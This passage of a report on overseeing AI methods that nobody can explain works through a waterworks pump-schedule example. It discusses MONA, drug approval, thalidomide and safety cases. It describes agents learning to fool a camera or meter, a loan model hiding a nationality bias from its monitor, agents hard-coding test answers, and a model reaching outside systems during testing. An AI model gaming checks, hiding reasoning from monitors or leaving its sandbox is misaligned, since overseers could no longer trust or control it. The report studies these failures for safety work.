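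Heath points out that we can learn little from the absence of hacking, because an agent that can hardly do anything may also be unable to cheat. He trained his agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting only once. With more training, the agents might have learned either to do the task or to cheat.

This kind of approval could reward an unexplained move if it resembled moves that had led to intended behaviour, but someone first has to label the examples as intended or hacked. Labelling is easy in a grid with one camera, and much harder in the cases MONA was designed for, where people can't recognise the hack.

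### Ignoring outcomes or using them

Suppose the engineer gives good marks to any safe schedule that looks clever, even if she can't see why it would work. Imagine 10,000 safe schedules that nobody can explain, of which 100 would save money. If they all look equally clever to her, they all get the same mark, and training won't reinforce the 100 that work any more than the rest. If some look cleverer than others, training will reinforce those more, whether or not they work.

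Readers raised this problem when Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA on an online forum. One suggested that a strong AI system could advise a weaker, more trusted one and earn reward only when the weaker system liked its advice. He argued that if the weaker system rewarded ideas it couldn't understand, it would receive "incomprehensible ideas full of impressive sounding nonsense" rather than strange ideas that worked. Another reader worried that MONA might settle on actions that seem impressive but are useless, in which case it would be better to let the overseer choose the actions.

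The grid world offers some support for this worry. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, and the agent avoided the camera trick better than it did with very noisy approval, although it had to look further ahead to learn the job. So if an overseer can't tell whether an action is useful, giving no approval may be safer than guessing.

A participant in the forum discussion suggested a strict rule that people rating an AI system's reasoning should prefer several steps they understand to a single leap they don't, even if the leap is correct. Although this rule discourages nonsense, it also discourages contained but unexplained methods.

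Alternatively, the engineer could check which schedules save money. She would then reward the 100 good ones, but also any schedule that fools the meter. Rating each schedule before she sees its result doesn't prevent this if she uses the results to improve her later ratings. Suppose a shared timer fools the meter. She sees no use in it this month, then notices that the bill fell and rates shared timers highly next month. The false saving still affects training, a month later.

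The same thing can happen with the weaker AI judge. A participant in the discussion pointed out that if developers also train the judge to succeed at the task, it learns to accept all the stronger system's advice and stops restraining that system. The overseer must choose between rewards that treat good unexplained methods the same as useless ones and rewards that can also favour successful tricks.

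### Measuring success in a sealed test

The engineer might reduce this problem by using results only to judge success and her own understanding only to judge safety. The split design sketched below is original to this report, and none of the experiments above tested it.

For a method m, let A(m) be 1 if the overseer can explain why m will stay within its constraints and have bounded side effects, and 0 otherwise. Let T(m) be its score in a sealed test. Training would then favour the methods with the highest

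A(m) · T(m).

The test is *sealed* if a method can raise its score only by doing the job better, and if nothing it does during the test can affect the outside world. The waterworks could use a disused tank with its own pumps, a closed loop of water and an accurate electricity meter. The engineer would judge each method's safety before it had a score, and only methods judged safe would be tested. A contained but unexplained schedule could now receive full reward, because the engineer would not have to forecast its savings.

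A schedule that looks impressive but saves no power would earn nothing, and a schedule would gain nothing by exploiting the old meter. In the earlier surge example, the old meter gave top scores to half the schedules that caused surges. If an accurate meter gives such schedules top scores no more often than others, the risk that a top-scoring schedule causes surges falls from 51 percent to 2 percent.

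But suppose power is very cheap for ten minutes every hour, so that starting both pumps together actually saves money. Half the surge-causing schedules might then earn top scores on a perfectly accurate meter, and the risk would be 51 percent again. The engineer could remove that risk by adding a constraint against surges, but only if she had thought of them. A sealed test removes false successes, but it leaves an incentive to succeed in ways that cause harm the constraints don't cover.

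The loan task shows the same weakness. In the task's records, nationality always predicted the right decision, so a sealed test based on those records would also reward bias. The overseer would have to catch the bias when judging safety, by comparing applications that differ only in nationality.

She also couldn't assume that the model would be open about its bias if nobody penalised it for that. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. A safety monitor may therefore be unreliable even if it is kept out of training.

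Farquhar and colleagues also object more broadly to combining judgments of a process with rewards for its outcome. Such training favours a process that looks good and scores well, so it can still teach strategies whose faults nobody can detect. This objection applies to the split design whenever A depends on how safe a method looks, because a large search will tend to find methods that exploit the engineer's mistakes. It applies less to the tank guard, whose proof covers every schedule, provided no schedule can make the proof's premises false.

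They mention a similar arrangement for data centres, where an agent could act freely inside a safe envelope that it isn't allowed to leave. They think such envelopes make sense where people know which actions are dangerous, but are hard to build in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to achieve the same thing.

The seal can also fail. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, by hard-coding the answers or exploiting the tests. A test on the spare tank could fail more subtly if it always used the same 30 days of demand, because repeated scoring could then favour a schedule that suited only those days. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. The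 engineers should therefore check the final schedule against a second set of days that they never use in training.

Harm from an approved method needs at least one of three failures. The method may affect the outside world during the test, the overseer's argument about a listed harm may be wrong, or the harm may be missing from her list. So

P(harm) ≤ P(leak) + P(false argument) + P(unlisted harm).

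These probabilities apply to the method that training selected, not to an average method. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a leak at 0.1 percent and the chance of a false argument at 1 percent. If surges are missing from the list and starting both pumps together saves money, the last term is at least 51 percent. Better proofs and a stronger seal would then hardly reduce the bound. A test that measures success wrongly can also increase the last two terms, because training may favour methods that do damage to get a false score.

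### Opaque work inside one step

Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision also allows opaque thinking in a sealed system, but its auditors have to understand why each proposal would be useful. A schedule that nobody can explain would therefore get little or no reward. The split design would reward that schedule if it were safe and passed the test, but it needs an accurate measure of success and a good list of constraints.

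MONA can reward unexplained success if the success occurs within one step. Suppose leaving the pumps off for an hour saves 30 euros, and the engineer expects replacing the water later to cost 36 euros. With a one-hour step, leaving them off earns 30 − 36 = −6 euros. If replacing the water that evening costs only 27 euros, for reasons she hasn't discovered, then with a one-day step the same action earns 30 − 27 = 3 euros. Training would favour the action under the longer step because the reward uses the actual cost instead of her forecast.

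Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar choice in terms of how many steps of real reward training counts. With a horizon of M further steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ · rᴵ(sᵢ₊ₘ, aᵢ₊ₘ) + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, aᵢ₊ₘ₊₁).

Training uses the real rewards up to the horizon and the overseer's forecast, rᴬ, for what comes after. If the horizon covered a whole game of Go, training would reward Move 37 for helping to win. But a longer horizon also allows training to reward more tricks. With a horizon of two days, for example, training would again favour putting both pumps on one timer, because the false saving comes on the second day.

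An agent can safely look further ahead when the trick is harder. In another version of the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues used semi-transparent boxes, so the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the trick. But developers usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered trick takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

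An agent with a short horizon can still carry out a long trick. It may take the first steps because they happen to earn reward by themselves, and then be close enough to finish it. Looking further ahead doesn't always raise the total reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

The usefulness of a very short step is hard to judge. In the forum discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah suggested that an overseer of a computer-using agent shouldn't rate every click, and that a step might contain perhaps 100 clicks.

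At the waterworks, no single step length would prevent every harm. A surge can crack a main within a one-minute step, while water goes stale over weeks of daily steps that may each look harmless. The engineers would still need separate safeguards against surges and stale water.

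## When endorsement without an explanation is justified

Doctors often prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995. If approving such drugs can be justified, an overseer might be able to justify approving an unexplained pump schedule in a similar way.

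The number of drugs like this depends on what counts as an explanation. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) cited reports that 7 percent of approved drugs have no known primary target, the molecule in the body through which a drug mainly acts, and that up to 18 percent lack a well-defined mechanism. They then used chemical software to predict the missing targets. They found most of them in papers that the databases had overlooked, and only 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had no known target.

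*A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) counted a molecule as a target only if it was responsible for the drug's benefit, and identified targets for 1,578 of about 1,670 drugs. That leaves roughly 5 percent without an identified target. Even a known target may explain little. The label of dronedarone, which treats irregular heartbeats, gives its mechanism as unknown. One database lists 18 proteins that the drug may act on and marks the role of each as uncertain.

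### What regulators require instead

According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the FDA doesn't require a company to know how its drug works if the drug is safe and has some benefit. A company that understands the mechanism may be able to shorten or skip the middle stage of testing. So in medicine, good evidence can take the place of an explanation, though having an explanation can reduce the evidence needed.

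Most of that evidence comes from trials. Under its 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA judges a drug's effectiveness by adequate, well-controlled investigations in patients. The drug's label sets the dose and lists precautions. After a drug goes on sale, the FDA requires reports of harmful reactions, because trials miss some of them. Most new drugs now reach the market with only one main trial to support them; AgencyIQ's *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA* reports 33 out of 50 for 2024. People in trials also tend to be younger and healthier than the patients who later take the drug, according to the medical journal AJMC (2025).

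Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000. The probability that nobody in the trial dies from it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them.

The proof about the water tank holds for every schedule if its premises are true, whereas a trial supports only a forecast about patients like those who took part. A trial can show that few participants were harmed without showing why the rest weren't, so a doctor who prescribes modafinil may lack safety understanding as well as success understanding. She relies on the drug's track record, and modafinil isn't a contained but unexplained method in the sense used here.

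Medicine therefore shows that people can reasonably use something they can't explain, but it doesn't show that a proof of containment is enough. A drug trial measures whether patients get better or get hurt, while the tank proof establishes nothing about the savings or the freshness of the water. Drugs also have an advantage over AI systems, because a compound stays the same through repeated trials, whereas developers can retrain an AI system until it passes.

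### A harm that nobody had tested for

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. Older sedatives killed many people by overdose, and thalidomide seemed remarkably safe in that respect. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, though nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, the drug had injured an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of whom had missing or malformed limbs.

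The company had checked for the danger people expected from a sedative, and the drug did well. Explaining why it made people sleepy might not have helped, since a drug can act differently on an embryo than on the brain, so somebody had to ask about embryos specifically.

Thalidomide later returned as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it. Researchers didn't identify cereblon, the protein through which it appears to harm embryos, until 2010. The regulators endorsed the drug before they could explain the harm, but they already knew that pregnant women had to avoid it.

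### London's argument and its critics

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors already make many decisions they can't explain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works, and an experienced doctor's hunch about a patient is as hard to inspect as a neural network. London is replying to people who object to using neural networks for diagnosis because nobody can follow how the networks reach their conclusions.

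London also thinks doctors have trusted explanations too much. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the tissue around it, because they believed taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene to protect people from lung cancer, but in one trial the people who took it got more lung cancer than those who didn't. London calls a general preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" when a less accurate system would lead to more deaths.

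London would approve a system for a specific task, but a good score alone wouldn't be enough. Researchers would first have to test it on varied data and look for the conditions in which it breaks down. Hospitals should then compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep auditing it as their patients and treatments change.

His critics have a good example in a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The ratings were accurate, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

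London answers that the network succeeded at its task, predicting deaths under normal care. Deciding who needs intensive care is a different task, and nobody had validated the network for it. That seems right, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks differ. In this case people noticed because they could see how the model treated asthma. A trial of the new admissions policy would also have revealed the mistake, but some patients might have died first.

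Other critics point out that a prediction helps patients only through what they and their doctors do with it, so a slightly less accurate system might save more lives if doctors can interpret it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against every unexplained system in medicine. A doctor who sees a strange recommendation can order another test before acting on it.

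London's argument supports using the AI's schedule at the waterworks if a good trial shows that it works and does no harm. But the stale water took weeks to become dangerous, and a one-month trial that recorded only the bill and the water level would have missed the danger.

### Borrowed answers

Zittrain calls the gap between having an answer and knowing why it works *intellectual debt*. Taking on this debt can be sensible. Patients benefited from aspirin for about a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and he thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation. The risk is that people won't know when the answer has stopped being true, whereas someone with a theory gets a warning when the theory starts to fail. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole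 with complete confidence.

Methods adopted without an explanation can also interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on sale for over 1.7 million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a second seller's, and the second seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). If the book had started at 50 dollars, it would have passed 1.7 million after 44 rounds.

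An overseer who checks methods one at a time can make the same mistake. Suppose the waterworks builds a second tank identical to the 480-square-metre one. Each tank has its own pumping station, AI schedule and guard. Each station draws up to 60 kilowatts, and both share a supply that can deliver 100. One engineer approves the first schedule because 60 is less than 100, and her colleague approves the second for the same reason. When both stations run at full power, they draw 120 kilowatts, the circuit breaker trips, and all the pumps stop. The proof for each tank depends on the pumps running whenever the guard signals them to, so neither proof applies.

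The two stations would run at the same time more often than by chance, because both schedules favor hours when electricity is cheap. If each station ran for a random 40 percent of the hours, they would overlap 16 percent of the time, but if both run during the cheapest 40 percent, they overlap whenever they run. On a hot day both tanks may run low, and the two guards will then overload the supply when people most need water.

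The engineers could limit each station to 50 kilowatts. If the flow is proportional to the power, each station then delivers 300 × 50/60 = 250 cubic metres an hour. Each tank can lose 240 at peak demand, so the guard can still raise the level, although only by (250 − 240)/480, or about 0.02 metres an hour, compared with 0.125 before, and both tank proofs hold again. Letting only one station run at a time would be worse, because each would deliver an average of only 150 cubic metres an hour, which is less than its tank can lose.

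In general, suppose n methods share a resource with capacity C. Checking that each uses no more than C isn't enough. The engineers can instead give each method a budget bᵢ such that

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ C,

and check each method against its own budget. This saves a huge amount of testing. Ten methods have 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, but only ten budgets. Drug regulators can't do anything so neat. The 1,578 drugs with known targets make more than 1.2 million pairs, and Zittrain says that in practice people discover harmful interactions once drugs are on the market.

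Budgets only work for a shared resource that somebody has identified. Zittrain therefore proposes a balance sheet, a record of everywhere people rely on answers they can't explain. He also proposes depositing copies of hidden data and algorithms where academics could study them. With such a record, the operators of a waterworks would at least know that two unexplained schedules depended on the same supply.

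### Conditions for endorsement

To argue that a contained but unexplained method is safe, an overseer first shows that the method will obey certain constraints and have only small side effects if the world matches her model. She then concludes that it won't do serious harm. This conclusion follows only if her constraints cover the serious harms and her model does match the world.

A model that was faithful when she approved the method can become false later, either because somebody adds another method, as with the second pumping station, or because circumstances change. So she also needs to check methods in combination, and her approval has to lapse when something it depends on changes. Both requirements are strictly part of having a faithful model, but they need separate attention because nobody rechecks an approved method by default.

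The overseer will sometimes be wrong in spite of all this, and she can limit the damage in advance. Let p be the chance that her argument fails in a given year. Let h be the harm per day if it does, t the number of days before somebody notices and stops the method, and k the harm that nobody can undo. Then

expected loss per year = p × (h × t + k).

Suppose the old electricity bill was 10,000 euros a month, so the schedule's 8 percent saving is worth 9,600 euros a year. The engineers think there is a 1 percent chance each year that the water will become unsafe for some reason they have overlooked, which would cost the town 20,000 euros a day in illness and lost work. For now, let k be zero. If they test the water often enough to stop the problem within 5 days, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 euros, and the schedule is worth using. If they use the same schedule and understand it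 equally well but take 60 days to stop the problem, the expected loss is 12,000 euros, and the schedule isn't worth using.

When k is large, testing more often doesn't help much. Some harms, such as damage to a child's limbs, can't be undone the way an engineer can drain a tank, which is why reversibility matters so much for methods that nobody can explain. The engineers also need a practical way to return to the old method, such as staff who still know how to run the old schedule.

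Scale matters because a mistake in the safety argument affects every town that relies on it. If 200 towns adopt the schedule on the same day, they share a single 1 percent chance that all 200 water supplies become unsafe together, rather than each facing an independent 1 percent chance. No town would then have clean water to give its neighbours. If one town uses the schedule for a year first, the other 199 can learn from what happens there.

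These conditions can be tested on cases from earlier in the report.

| Case | Do the conditions allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | Yes | The program could only place stones, and the worst result was a lost game |
| Google's data centre cooling | Yes, if the operators' limits were right | A local system checked each action, and the operating range was narrow |
| Thalidomide in 1957 | No | Nobody had checked for harm to embryos, the harm was permanent, and sales spread quickly |
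| The biased loan model | No | The monitor couldn't detect the rule-breaking it was meant to catch |
| Two 60-kilowatt pumping stations | Not until somebody sets budgets | Each schedule passed only its own check |
| Thompson's circuit, moved to a new position on its chip | Not without a new test | Its behaviour depended on where it was |

Hindsight makes the conditions look better than they are. We now know that thalidomide harms embryos. In 1957 an overseer would have had to notice that nobody had asked whether it did, and no procedure can guarantee that a list of harms is complete. The impact measures described earlier can help, but only with effects the model includes. Reversibility and limited scale are more dependable because they don't require anyone to guess the danger. An overseer in 1957 could have said that any new drug might do permanent harm, and that thousands of patients should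 take it under close observation before millions did.

She can also ask what a method can affect. The pump schedule can only switch pumps on and off. An engineer can list what this changes directly, such as the level, age and pressure of the water, the wear on the pumps and the load on the power supply. She can then ask a specialist about each one. This list is much shorter than a list of all the ways people can come to harm, and she would probably have found both the surges and the stale water this way. This won't work for an AI agent with an internet connection, which can affect almost anything.

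The conditions can partly substitute for one another. A complete, machine-checked argument would make it less important that the method can be undone. A cheap trial that is easy to undo can be justified with a less complete list of harms. But a method fails the most important conditions if it could do permanent, large-scale damage through effects nobody can list. If an AI system designed a microbe to clean up oil spills, and nobody could explain why it worked, a proof that it doesn't infect humans wouldn't justify releasing it into the sea. Knowing how it digested oil would at least suggest what else it might digest.

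An approval without an explanation also has to lapse more easily. If the tariff changes, an engineer has to check the savings again unless they know that the savings come from keeping the tank low. The tank guard protects the water level through all such changes, so that part of the approval can stand.

### Relying on a check or on the system

An overseer who relies on a check doesn't have to trust the system that proposed the method. If she approves the method because the system recommended it, she is *deferring* to the system. To tell the difference, she can ask whether her reasons would still be good if the system were trying to deceive her. The guard would keep the tank from running dry even under a schedule designed to empty it, whereas the system's assurance that the water was fresh would be worthless if the system were deceptive.

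*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a far more extreme case, in which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of building their own successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and would be in trouble if the systems turned out to be seeking power. People can also defer on some tasks and keep control of others.

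Deference requires much more of an AI system than a check does. The system must not be scheming against people, and it has to do good work on vague, difficult problems where nobody can judge the results. In a post, Redwood Research expects deference to become harder to avoid as AI improves, because people who refuse to defer will fall behind. By a personal estimate in the post, AI systems that start out well have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over rivals, but starting out well is the difficult part. Redwood also warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be much better.

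An engineer can easily slip from using an AI system's suggestions to deferring to its judgment. Suppose she asks the system what could go wrong with its schedule, and it mentions pressure surges, which she hadn't considered. She can add a limit on surges without trusting the system, since the limit is useful whoever thought of it. But if she stops looking for other dangers because the system's list seems thorough, she is deferring to it on whether any are missing, the one question her own checks can't answer.

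### What current standards ask for

The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act don't apply yet. When they do, providers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to avoid relying on the system too much, override it, and stop it safely. High-risk systems include safety components in a water supply, although a schedule that only saves electricity might not count.

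Knowing a system's limitations means knowing when it will fail, which is the practical side of success understanding. But an overseer could learn some limitations from tests without knowing their cause. Article 14 therefore requires some success understanding but not an explanation. The safety understanding it requires is mainly knowing when to step in, and a stop button doesn't help against a hazard that nobody has tested for.

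A *safety case* requires safety understanding more directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the pump schedule, it would set out the proof about the water level, the limit on surges, the test results for the water and the evidence for each premise. The definition doesn't require an explanation of the savings, though one could strengthen the case, for instance by showing that the schedule doesn't depend on the faulty meter. Because the argument applies to a given context, a safety case for one pumping station doesn't cover two on the same supply.

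A safety case written just before deployment may come too late for the most capable AI systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. In August 2026 the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in response, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Sandboxes, network limits and permissions restrict what a model can reach, and engineers can apply them without knowing why the model performs well.

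Developers could write a safety case before such a training run begins. Nobody could explain the methods the model would learn, since it wouldn't have learned them yet, so the case would have to rest on what the model can access during training, how quickly people would notice a problem, and whether they could stop it. Redwood Research says that ideally developers would need something like a safety case before each increase in capability, but it doubts this will happen.
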